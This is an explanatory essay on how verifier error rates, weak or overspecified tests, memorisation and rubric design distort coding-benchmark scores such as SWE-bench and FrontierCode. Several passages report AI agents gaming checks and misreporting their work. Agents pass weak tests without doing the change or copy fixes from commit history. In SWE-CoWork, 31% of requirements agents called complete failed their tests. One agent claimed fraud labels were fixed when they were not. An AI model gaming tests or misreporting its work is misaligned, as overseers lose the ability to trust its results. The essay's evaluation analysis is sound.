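If the verifier has the same *s* and *f* for two models, the better model has the higher expected pass rate as long as *J* is above zero. This isn't guaranteed if the verifier's error rates differ between the models. Suppose Model B gets only 55% of the tasks right, but its wrong answers are more plausible, so the verifier accepts 30% of them.

| | True rate | *s* | *f* | Observed pass rate |
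|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Model B | 55% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 57.5% |

Model B's measured pass rate is 5.5 points higher than Model A's, although its true pass rate is 5 points lower. Its measured rate would be higher than Model A's for any *f* above about 0.18.

On the train puzzles, for example, GPT-5 nano would have ranked far above GPT-5 under the original verifier, because the verifier's *f* was much higher for GPT-5 nano. On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu note that the stronger SWE-ABS tests changed the rank of all 30 top submissions. Many of these submissions had similar scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

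False rejections can also affect models unevenly. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. These gains differ by up to 5.4 points, so two submissions closer than that could change places in the ranking.

### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error random if, among equally correct answers, it doesn't depend on the question or the response. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Random errors average out over many tasks, but systematic errors don't, so adding tasks can make a wrong ranking look more certain.

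Training experiments show that the two kinds of verifier error affect training differently. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the verifier's verdicts were reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, the verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

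Errors can also cluster by task. Two verifiers can both have an average *s* of 0.80 but err differently. The first rejects each correct answer with a 20% chance, while the second rejects every correct answer on 20% of the tasks and none on the rest. A perfect model given one attempt per task scores about 80% with either verifier. Given five attempts, it passes nearly every task with the first but still only 80% with the second. The model-written verifiers that Yin and colleagues tested mostly made clustered errors.

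If wrongful rejections cluster on hard tasks, they lower strong models' scores the most. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose two models both solve 100 easy problems, and one of them also solves 60 hard ones. At those rejection rates, its lead would appear to be about 31 problems instead of 60.

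### Error rates from older models

Applying one model's *s* and *f* to another assumes that the verifier errs at the same rates on both models' answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested this on HumanEval, using the original tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ suites as the truth. Across 17 models, *f* rose almost in step with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only on unusual ones that the original tests don't include.

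Suppose a new model passes 90% of the tasks and the tests reject no correct programs. The corrected rate is 89.8% with Vicuna's *f* and 85.5% with GPT-4o's.

Iyengar found a similar pattern in reward models, which score each answer instead of passing or failing it. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar set each Llama model's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so evaluators have to measure *f* again for each new model.

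### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Many systems generate answers until one passes a check and then submit that one. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is the share of acceptances that are correct. The table uses *s* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.10, as before.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the accepted answer is right | Average attempts needed |
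|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 77% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 30% | 7.4 |
| 1% | 7% | 9.3 |

More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that the passing answer is right. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time and has up to 20 attempts, stopping when the verifier accepts an answer. The verifier accepts an answer in 94% of cases, but the accepted answer is right in only 28% of all cases. At least one of 20 attempts would be right 64% of the time, but the verifier often accepts a wrong answer first. An evaluation that counts a task as solved if any of the 20 attempts passes would report 94%.

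Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP. They let models retry until a program passed the original tests, then checked the accepted programs with the extended suites. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The researchers point out that this gap would not have shown up if the original tests had also served as the benchmark. A system that retries therefore needs one set of tests to choose an answer and another to grade it.

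This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that weaker models have a *lower* *f*, because *f* is the share of wrong programs that are accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues use "false positives" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with an *f* of 1.5%, a strong one is right 90% of the time with an *f* of 31%, and the tests accept every correct program. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The tests reject nearly all of the weak model's wrong programs, but it writes so many that the few they miss make up a larger share of its accepted programs.

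Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. Models solve easy tasks in the first few attempts, so programs accepted later come mostly from hard tasks and are more often wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The numbers depend on the extended tests, which reject some correct programs on MBPP, so the true limit may be less severe there.

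*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts checked accepted answers and found that more of them were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated how many accepted answers were wrong.

Asking several judges doesn't always help, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge with a majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised *s* from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised *f* from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on the science questions in GPQA, the extra calls increased the share of tasks with a correct final answer by up to 4.8 points.

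A strict check can also lower the score of a system that gets only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a model-based filter reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1% because it discarded correct patches and the agent could not try again. Retries reduce the harm from false rejections but increase the harm from false acceptances. With a proof checker, the false-acceptance rate *f* is close to zero if the formal statement is sound, so a model can retry any number of times.

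### How models passed broken tasks

OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% rate exceeds the 70% limit, called a noise ceiling, that one might expect if about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken.

A model can score above the ceiling because some of the broken tasks have tests weak enough to pass. The table shows what share of the broken tasks a model must pass to score 80.3%.

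| Share of tasks broken | If it passes every sound task | If it passes 90% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agent-assisted review) | 28% | 55% |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 42% | 62% |

Weak tests explain some of these passes. The engineers labeled them the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A model that passed all of those tasks and every sound task would score 75.3%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a fifth of the other broken tasks. If it passed only 90% of the sound tasks, it would have to pass almost half of the other broken tasks to reach that score.

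OpenAI may have missed some weak tests, since its pipeline relied partly on records of failed attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports that lenient tests were among the most common problems in an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task was to let people with an invitation register without an email address, but both tests supplied an email address. If OpenAI counted such tasks as sound, models may have passed them without implementing the requested change, which could help explain a high pass rate on "sound" tasks.

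**Correct guesses** explain more. A hidden test may require a particular list order or error message, and a model that follows the project's conventions will sometimes make the same choice as the developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the top submissions solved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as overspecified. A similar rate on SWE-Bench Pro would bring the score to 80.3% if the model also passed nearly all the sound tasks. But the top submissions may have solved some of the overspecified tasks from memory.

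Guessing can't explain every pass. One test quoted in the LessWrong audit checks an operator called "is not one of". It expects false for the value 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, though the right answer is true. The test therefore fails a correct implementation and passes one that repeats the developer's bug.

**Memory of the published solution** is the third explanation. To check for it in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to Django's login code from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's identifier alone. These results show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how often this helped them during an evaluation.

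*The SWE-Bench Illusion* gives broader but less direct evidence. Models given only the text of an issue named the file containing the bug up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% for projects outside SWE-bench. Some of that difference may come from general familiarity with popular projects rather than memorised fixes.

In February 2026, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Later releases raised more concern. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 both mention signs of memorisation in footnotes to their scores.

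Anthropic has argued that memorisation doesn't explain its models' improvement. In a footnote quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*, it says that Opus 4.7 keeps its lead over Opus 4.6 when problems that show signs of memorisation are removed. *SWE-bench*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that removing 8–15% of the problems narrowed that model's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence about the gaps between the models, but the scores themselves could still be too high. The screen checks mainly for copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that has memorised only one hidden detail, such as the `edit_only` parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled on a Django task.

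Weak tests and good guesses could account for most of the passes above 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. The evidence for memorization is stronger on SWE-bench Verified. Some models also copied fixes from the commit history, which doesn't require memorization. Outsiders can't determine how much each factor contributed because OpenAI has not published its label for each task.

VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's audit found SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers rejected correct implementations 24% of the time. A model with that error rate could score at most 76%, whether the rate is a share of correct answers or of all answers. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have had correct answers rejected at a lower rate than the models in Datacurve's sample.

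### Dropping, repairing or reweighting faulty tasks

Dropping a faulty task is the simplest remedy. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports using 484 of the 500 tasks, mostly because the others have faulty environments. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The effect is usually small. Epoch AI calculates that removing the faulty tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

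Dropping overspecified tasks would change scores far more. Without the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, the average score of the top 30 submissions would rise from about 75% to 88%, leaving much less room to tell good models apart. The remaining tasks would also be easier on average, since the judges flagged hard tasks more often, and wrong patches that pass on those tasks would still be counted as correct.

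Repairing a faulty task keeps it in the benchmark but takes more work than removing it. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revised set, changed 102 of 119 tasks that people had reported as faulty, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Evaluators also have to check that a repaired test has not become too loose.

Reweighting gives doubtful tasks less influence on the score, which makes sense when a test is only somewhat unreliable. A test that rejects every answer has a *J* of zero and gives no information about the model, so its task should get a weight of zero. Choosing weights also involves judgement, and evaluators who choose them after seeing the results could favour a particular model. It is safer to fix the weights in advance, or to publish one score for all tasks and another for the cleaner ones, as Ganhotra suggests.

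### Auditing only failures or only passes

Auditing only one kind of verdict can make a score less accurate. In the first example, Model A answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, so its true score is 60%. The verifier passed 48 of those correct answers and 4 wrong ones, so the observed score is 52%. Auditing only the passes would remove the 4 wrong answers and lower the score to 48%, further from the true score.

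| What a perfect auditor reviews | Changes | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the failures | 12 correct answers restored | 64% |
| Only the passes | 4 wrong answers removed | 48% |
| Both | Both | 60% |

Reviewing only the passes moves the score further from the truth, although every change the auditor makes is right.

Most of the large audits of code benchmarks check only passes or only failures. TestJack and SWE-ABS looked for wrong patches among those that had passed, while Aggarwal and Hu regraded patches that had failed. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS lowered the leading submission's score by more than 16 points, and Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests would raise each top submission's score by at least 6.6 points. Neither result is a corrected score, and adding the two changes would not produce one, because each method also makes mistakes.

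To avoid the bias, auditors can take a random sample of passes and another of failures, then judge both without seeing the verdicts. The true rate is then

*p* = *a* × (share of passes that are right) + (1 − *a*) × (share of failures that are right)

For Model A, 48 of the 52 passing answers and 12 of the 48 failing answers are correct, so *p* is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. This formula doesn't use *s* or *f*. But the two shares depend on how good the model is, so evaluators have to draw new samples for each model they compare.

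## Requirements that programs leave unchecked

Even a perfectly corrected pass rate covers only the requirements that the evaluators counted as part of correctness, and the people who receive the work usually have others. In one task from *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents can act like senior engineers, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests. The software could already split donations, so the agent should have pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user needed. No test of the new system could have caught the mistake of building it.

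Other patches do what the user asked, but in a way the project's maintainers would reject. They may duplicate existing code, break the project's conventions or change unrelated files. Whether a verifier should accept them depends on what the score is meant to measure, as with the response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," on IFBench. Accepting them is correct if the score measures only whether a bug is gone, but is a false acceptance if it measures whether a model can do a developer's job.

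### Would maintainers merge the passing patches?

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Five models from 2024 and 2025 had written 265 patches that passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any.

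Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the passing AI patches. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, or 35 points without the adjustment.

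The adjustment treats the rejections of human patches as noise that affects AI patches equally. Some of those rejections may instead reflect standards that have changed since the merge. But the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so most of the objections were probably minor. When METR counted as mergeable any patch that passed the tests and was rated above 80%, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

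Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue and others broke existing code. Better tests could have caught both problems. The rest had poor style or didn't follow the project's standards. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which a pass rate doesn't measure. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

Merge rates may also improve more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, but it shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim that these models were incapable of writing mergeable code.

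### FrontierCode's criteria for a merge

Because asking maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow, the software company Cognition has them write down their criteria in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

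The criteria use six methods:

| What the method checks | How it works | Does it use a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests | No |
| Build, style and existing features | Runs a command, which must finish without an error | No |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail | No |
| Behaviour on open-ended tasks | Adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together, then runs the tests | Yes, to adapt them |
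| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines the patch may change | Sometimes, to judge where a change belongs |
| Code quality | Compares the patch with a written criterion | Yes |

Three of the six methods are purely executable, but Lu and colleagues don't report how many criteria use each method, so the executable share of the grade is unknown.

The check on the agent's own tests cleverly uses a program to judge something that usually takes a reviewer, but an agent could meet this criterion with a test that imports its new function and checks nothing. That test would fail on the original code because the function is missing there, which is also enough to make the hidden tests for pylint-4551 fail.

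One task shows that the criteria cover more than a program's behaviour. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to standard error. The printed output is identical to that of the maintainers' version, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. A blocker requires the whole message to go through the function, so this patch scores zero.

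The maintainers' objection is reasonable, but the prompt doesn't specify how to handle the later lines. If an inherited test had imposed a comparable choice, auditors might well have called it overspecified. Quality criteria, like tests, can be too strict, and they are harder to audit because running two patches doesn't show which is more maintainable. To look for faults in the criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a lazy or wrong solution, then tries to fail with a valid alternative. The author also writes four solutions that should earn different scores between 0 and 100%.

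Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, keeps most of this method but draws on 55% more repositories, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on *thoroughness*, meaning correctness requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the prompt and the code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

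At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality, so these scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The share of patches without a blocking fault is at least as high as the score. The new version also separates models more clearly, with Opus 5.5 leading Kimi K3 by 28 points, compared with 10 on version 1.1.

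Cognition contrasts its short prompts with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that lists the graph types the agent can ignore and the exact speed-up the hidden verifier requires. Adding missing requirements to the prompt, as SWE-Bench Pro did, makes a strict test fair, but the agent no longer has to work out what the project needs. A prompt that leaves them out tests that ability, but someone has to decide which requirements a competent developer would infer. Most developers would probably expect an agent to fix the parallel bug, but they might disagree more about the multi-line warnings.

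### Partial and complete work in SWE-CoWork

A large gap between partial and complete success can look like evidence that tests miss something important. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments starts with a brief handover note, and the agent has to collect the requirements from colleagues and documents, resolve contradictions and write the code. An assignment's key requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, according to the German news article *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026).

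In *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 7 and 8 of the assignments, respectively. The low completion rate is not evidence of requirements that programs can't check, although Faisal presents the result as a contrast between passing tests and finishing the job. The agents' work was graded with private executable tests, and the two models failed more than a third of the fail-to-pass tests.

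Suppose an agent must pass every test to complete an assignment, and it has a 63% chance of passing each one independently. It would complete 10% of assignments with five tests (0.63⁵) and 6% of those with six. A handful of separate requirements per assignment would be enough to produce a completion rate of about 8%.

Another of Xuan's results doesn't fit this simple model. Giving GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start raised its share of passed tests by about 16 points, to roughly 79%. Under the simple model, its completion rate should then have risen to between 24% and 31%, but it didn't change. Almost every assignment must still have had at least one obstacle that the extra information didn't remove. That obstacle could be a difficult requirement or a test for something the requirements don't specify, and the completion rate doesn't show which.

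The tests also revealed false reports, as 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed their tests. The benchmark can detect such failures because its tests are linked to individual requirements. Without such a link, a grader has to read the report and compare it with the work. In *sudo L7*, Opus 5.5 reported that it had fixed the fraud labels in a dataset while known labelling problems remained. It failed the task, although it had repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5.

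### What programs predict about people's choices

Even a maintainer's written criteria may not capture everything they care about. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much programs and written criteria leave out. They collected people's choices in seven fields, including which code changes maintainers merged, which mathematics answers askers accepted and which stories readers upvoted.

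They then compared three ways of predicting these choices. One predictor received only the results of programs run on each text. Another also received a language model's scores on written criteria. The third was a model trained on the texts themselves. For each predictor, they calculated the AUC, the chance that it ranks a text people chose above one they didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the share of predictable preference that a predictor captures is

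(AUC − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, programs and written criteria together reached 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the programs and criteria therefore captured 57% of predictable preference. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80% of predictable preference. On software tasks, programs and written criteria together missed between 8% and 28% of it.

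In this study, "verifiable" applies to any fixed procedure that a computer can run on a text, from measuring its length to compiling it as code. For merged code changes, the most useful programs ran the software and checked whether the patch applied, whether failing tests now passed and whether passing tests now failed. For stories, one program estimated the shape of the plot from the paragraphs and the density of verbs. Its output is repeatable, but it can't confirm that the plot is good because it only measures a pattern in the wording that may accompany a good plot.

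Programs for mathematics included checks of formulas and proofs, but these checks barely predicted which answers people accepted. Their AUC was at most 0.55, compared with about 0.65 for written criteria such as a brief argument that skips no steps. This may be because many of the rejected answers were also correct, and people chose the clearest.

A program can check an essential requirement and still not help predict people's choices. No maintainer would merge a patch that didn't compile, but if every submitted patch compiles, a compilation check can't predict which ones maintainers will merge. This is a limit of the method, because the 13% to 80% range describes how well programs explain people's choices, and the share of requirements they can check may be quite different.

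The unexplained part is also hard to interpret. Spangher and colleagues removed many misleading signals, such as the time of a post, and tested whether more criteria or better judges would close the gap, but they don't claim that the unexplained part is tacit knowledge, which people share but can't put into words. A popular choice also isn't necessarily a good one. In software, though, the written criteria that best predicted a merge are recognisably good practice. They include writing a message that explains what changed and why, and limiting the change to a single purpose, neither of which ordinary test suites check.

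### Judging what the tests leave out

Experts can judge the finished work, as they do for GDPval, and can object to something nobody thought to write down in advance, such as a second system for splitting donations. But expert judgements are slow, often conflict, as GDPval's did, and must be repeated for every new model. More detailed instructions may not make experts agree. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. The inspectors disagreed less when they reviewed one another's work, but adding rules did not reduce the disagreement.

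Rubrics scored by language models use the experts' time more efficiently, because a maintainer writes the criteria once and a model can then apply them to thousands of patches. This is the only practical way to grade readability or design on that scale. But the judge makes mistakes, and the rubric contains only what its author could express. In the preference study, when the full model and the predictor based on programs and written criteria favoured different answers to a mathematics question, the full model's choice was the accepted answer 1.4 times as often as the predictor's. When they disagreed about which academic papers would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

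Many newer benchmarks use programs for only part of the grade. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks whose weighted criteria are mostly executable, with blockers for faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge a patch. Nearly half of the tasks include valid alternative, lazy or adversarial control patches, which the grader has to classify correctly. Senior SWE-Bench, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, adds separate requirements for a rubric, bloat, good practice and relative taste. With such a mixture, evaluators can settle questions of behaviour by running the code and need a model's opinion only for the rest.

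But a combined score can hide why a patch failed. On FrontierCode, a patch that works but splits its warnings between two streams gets the same zero as a patch that doesn't compile. Extra blockers also give the grader more chances to reject a good patch. If evaluators published the pass rate on the executable checks next to the combined score, readers could see whether a model writes broken code or working code that the maintainers dislike.

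Finally, evaluators can keep the program as it is and claim less for the score. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures the quality that people use its score to describe. Spangher and colleagues cite Messick's 1994 argument that any fixed set of criteria underrepresents that quality. If he is right, the problem lies partly in what evaluators claim. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified supports the statement that 80% of the patches passed the selected tests. Evaluators also need the error rates *s* and *f* to say that the model fixed 80% of the bugs. They need maintainers' decisions to say that maintainers would merge 80% of the patches.

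A claim that the model saves developers time needs another kind of evidence. In a 2025 study, METR found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, although the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Narrower claims take almost no effort and make a score harder to misread, but they don't establish whether an agent's patches are worth merging. To find out, a company still has to ask its own maintainers to review some of them, preferably mixed with patches written by people and with all names removed.
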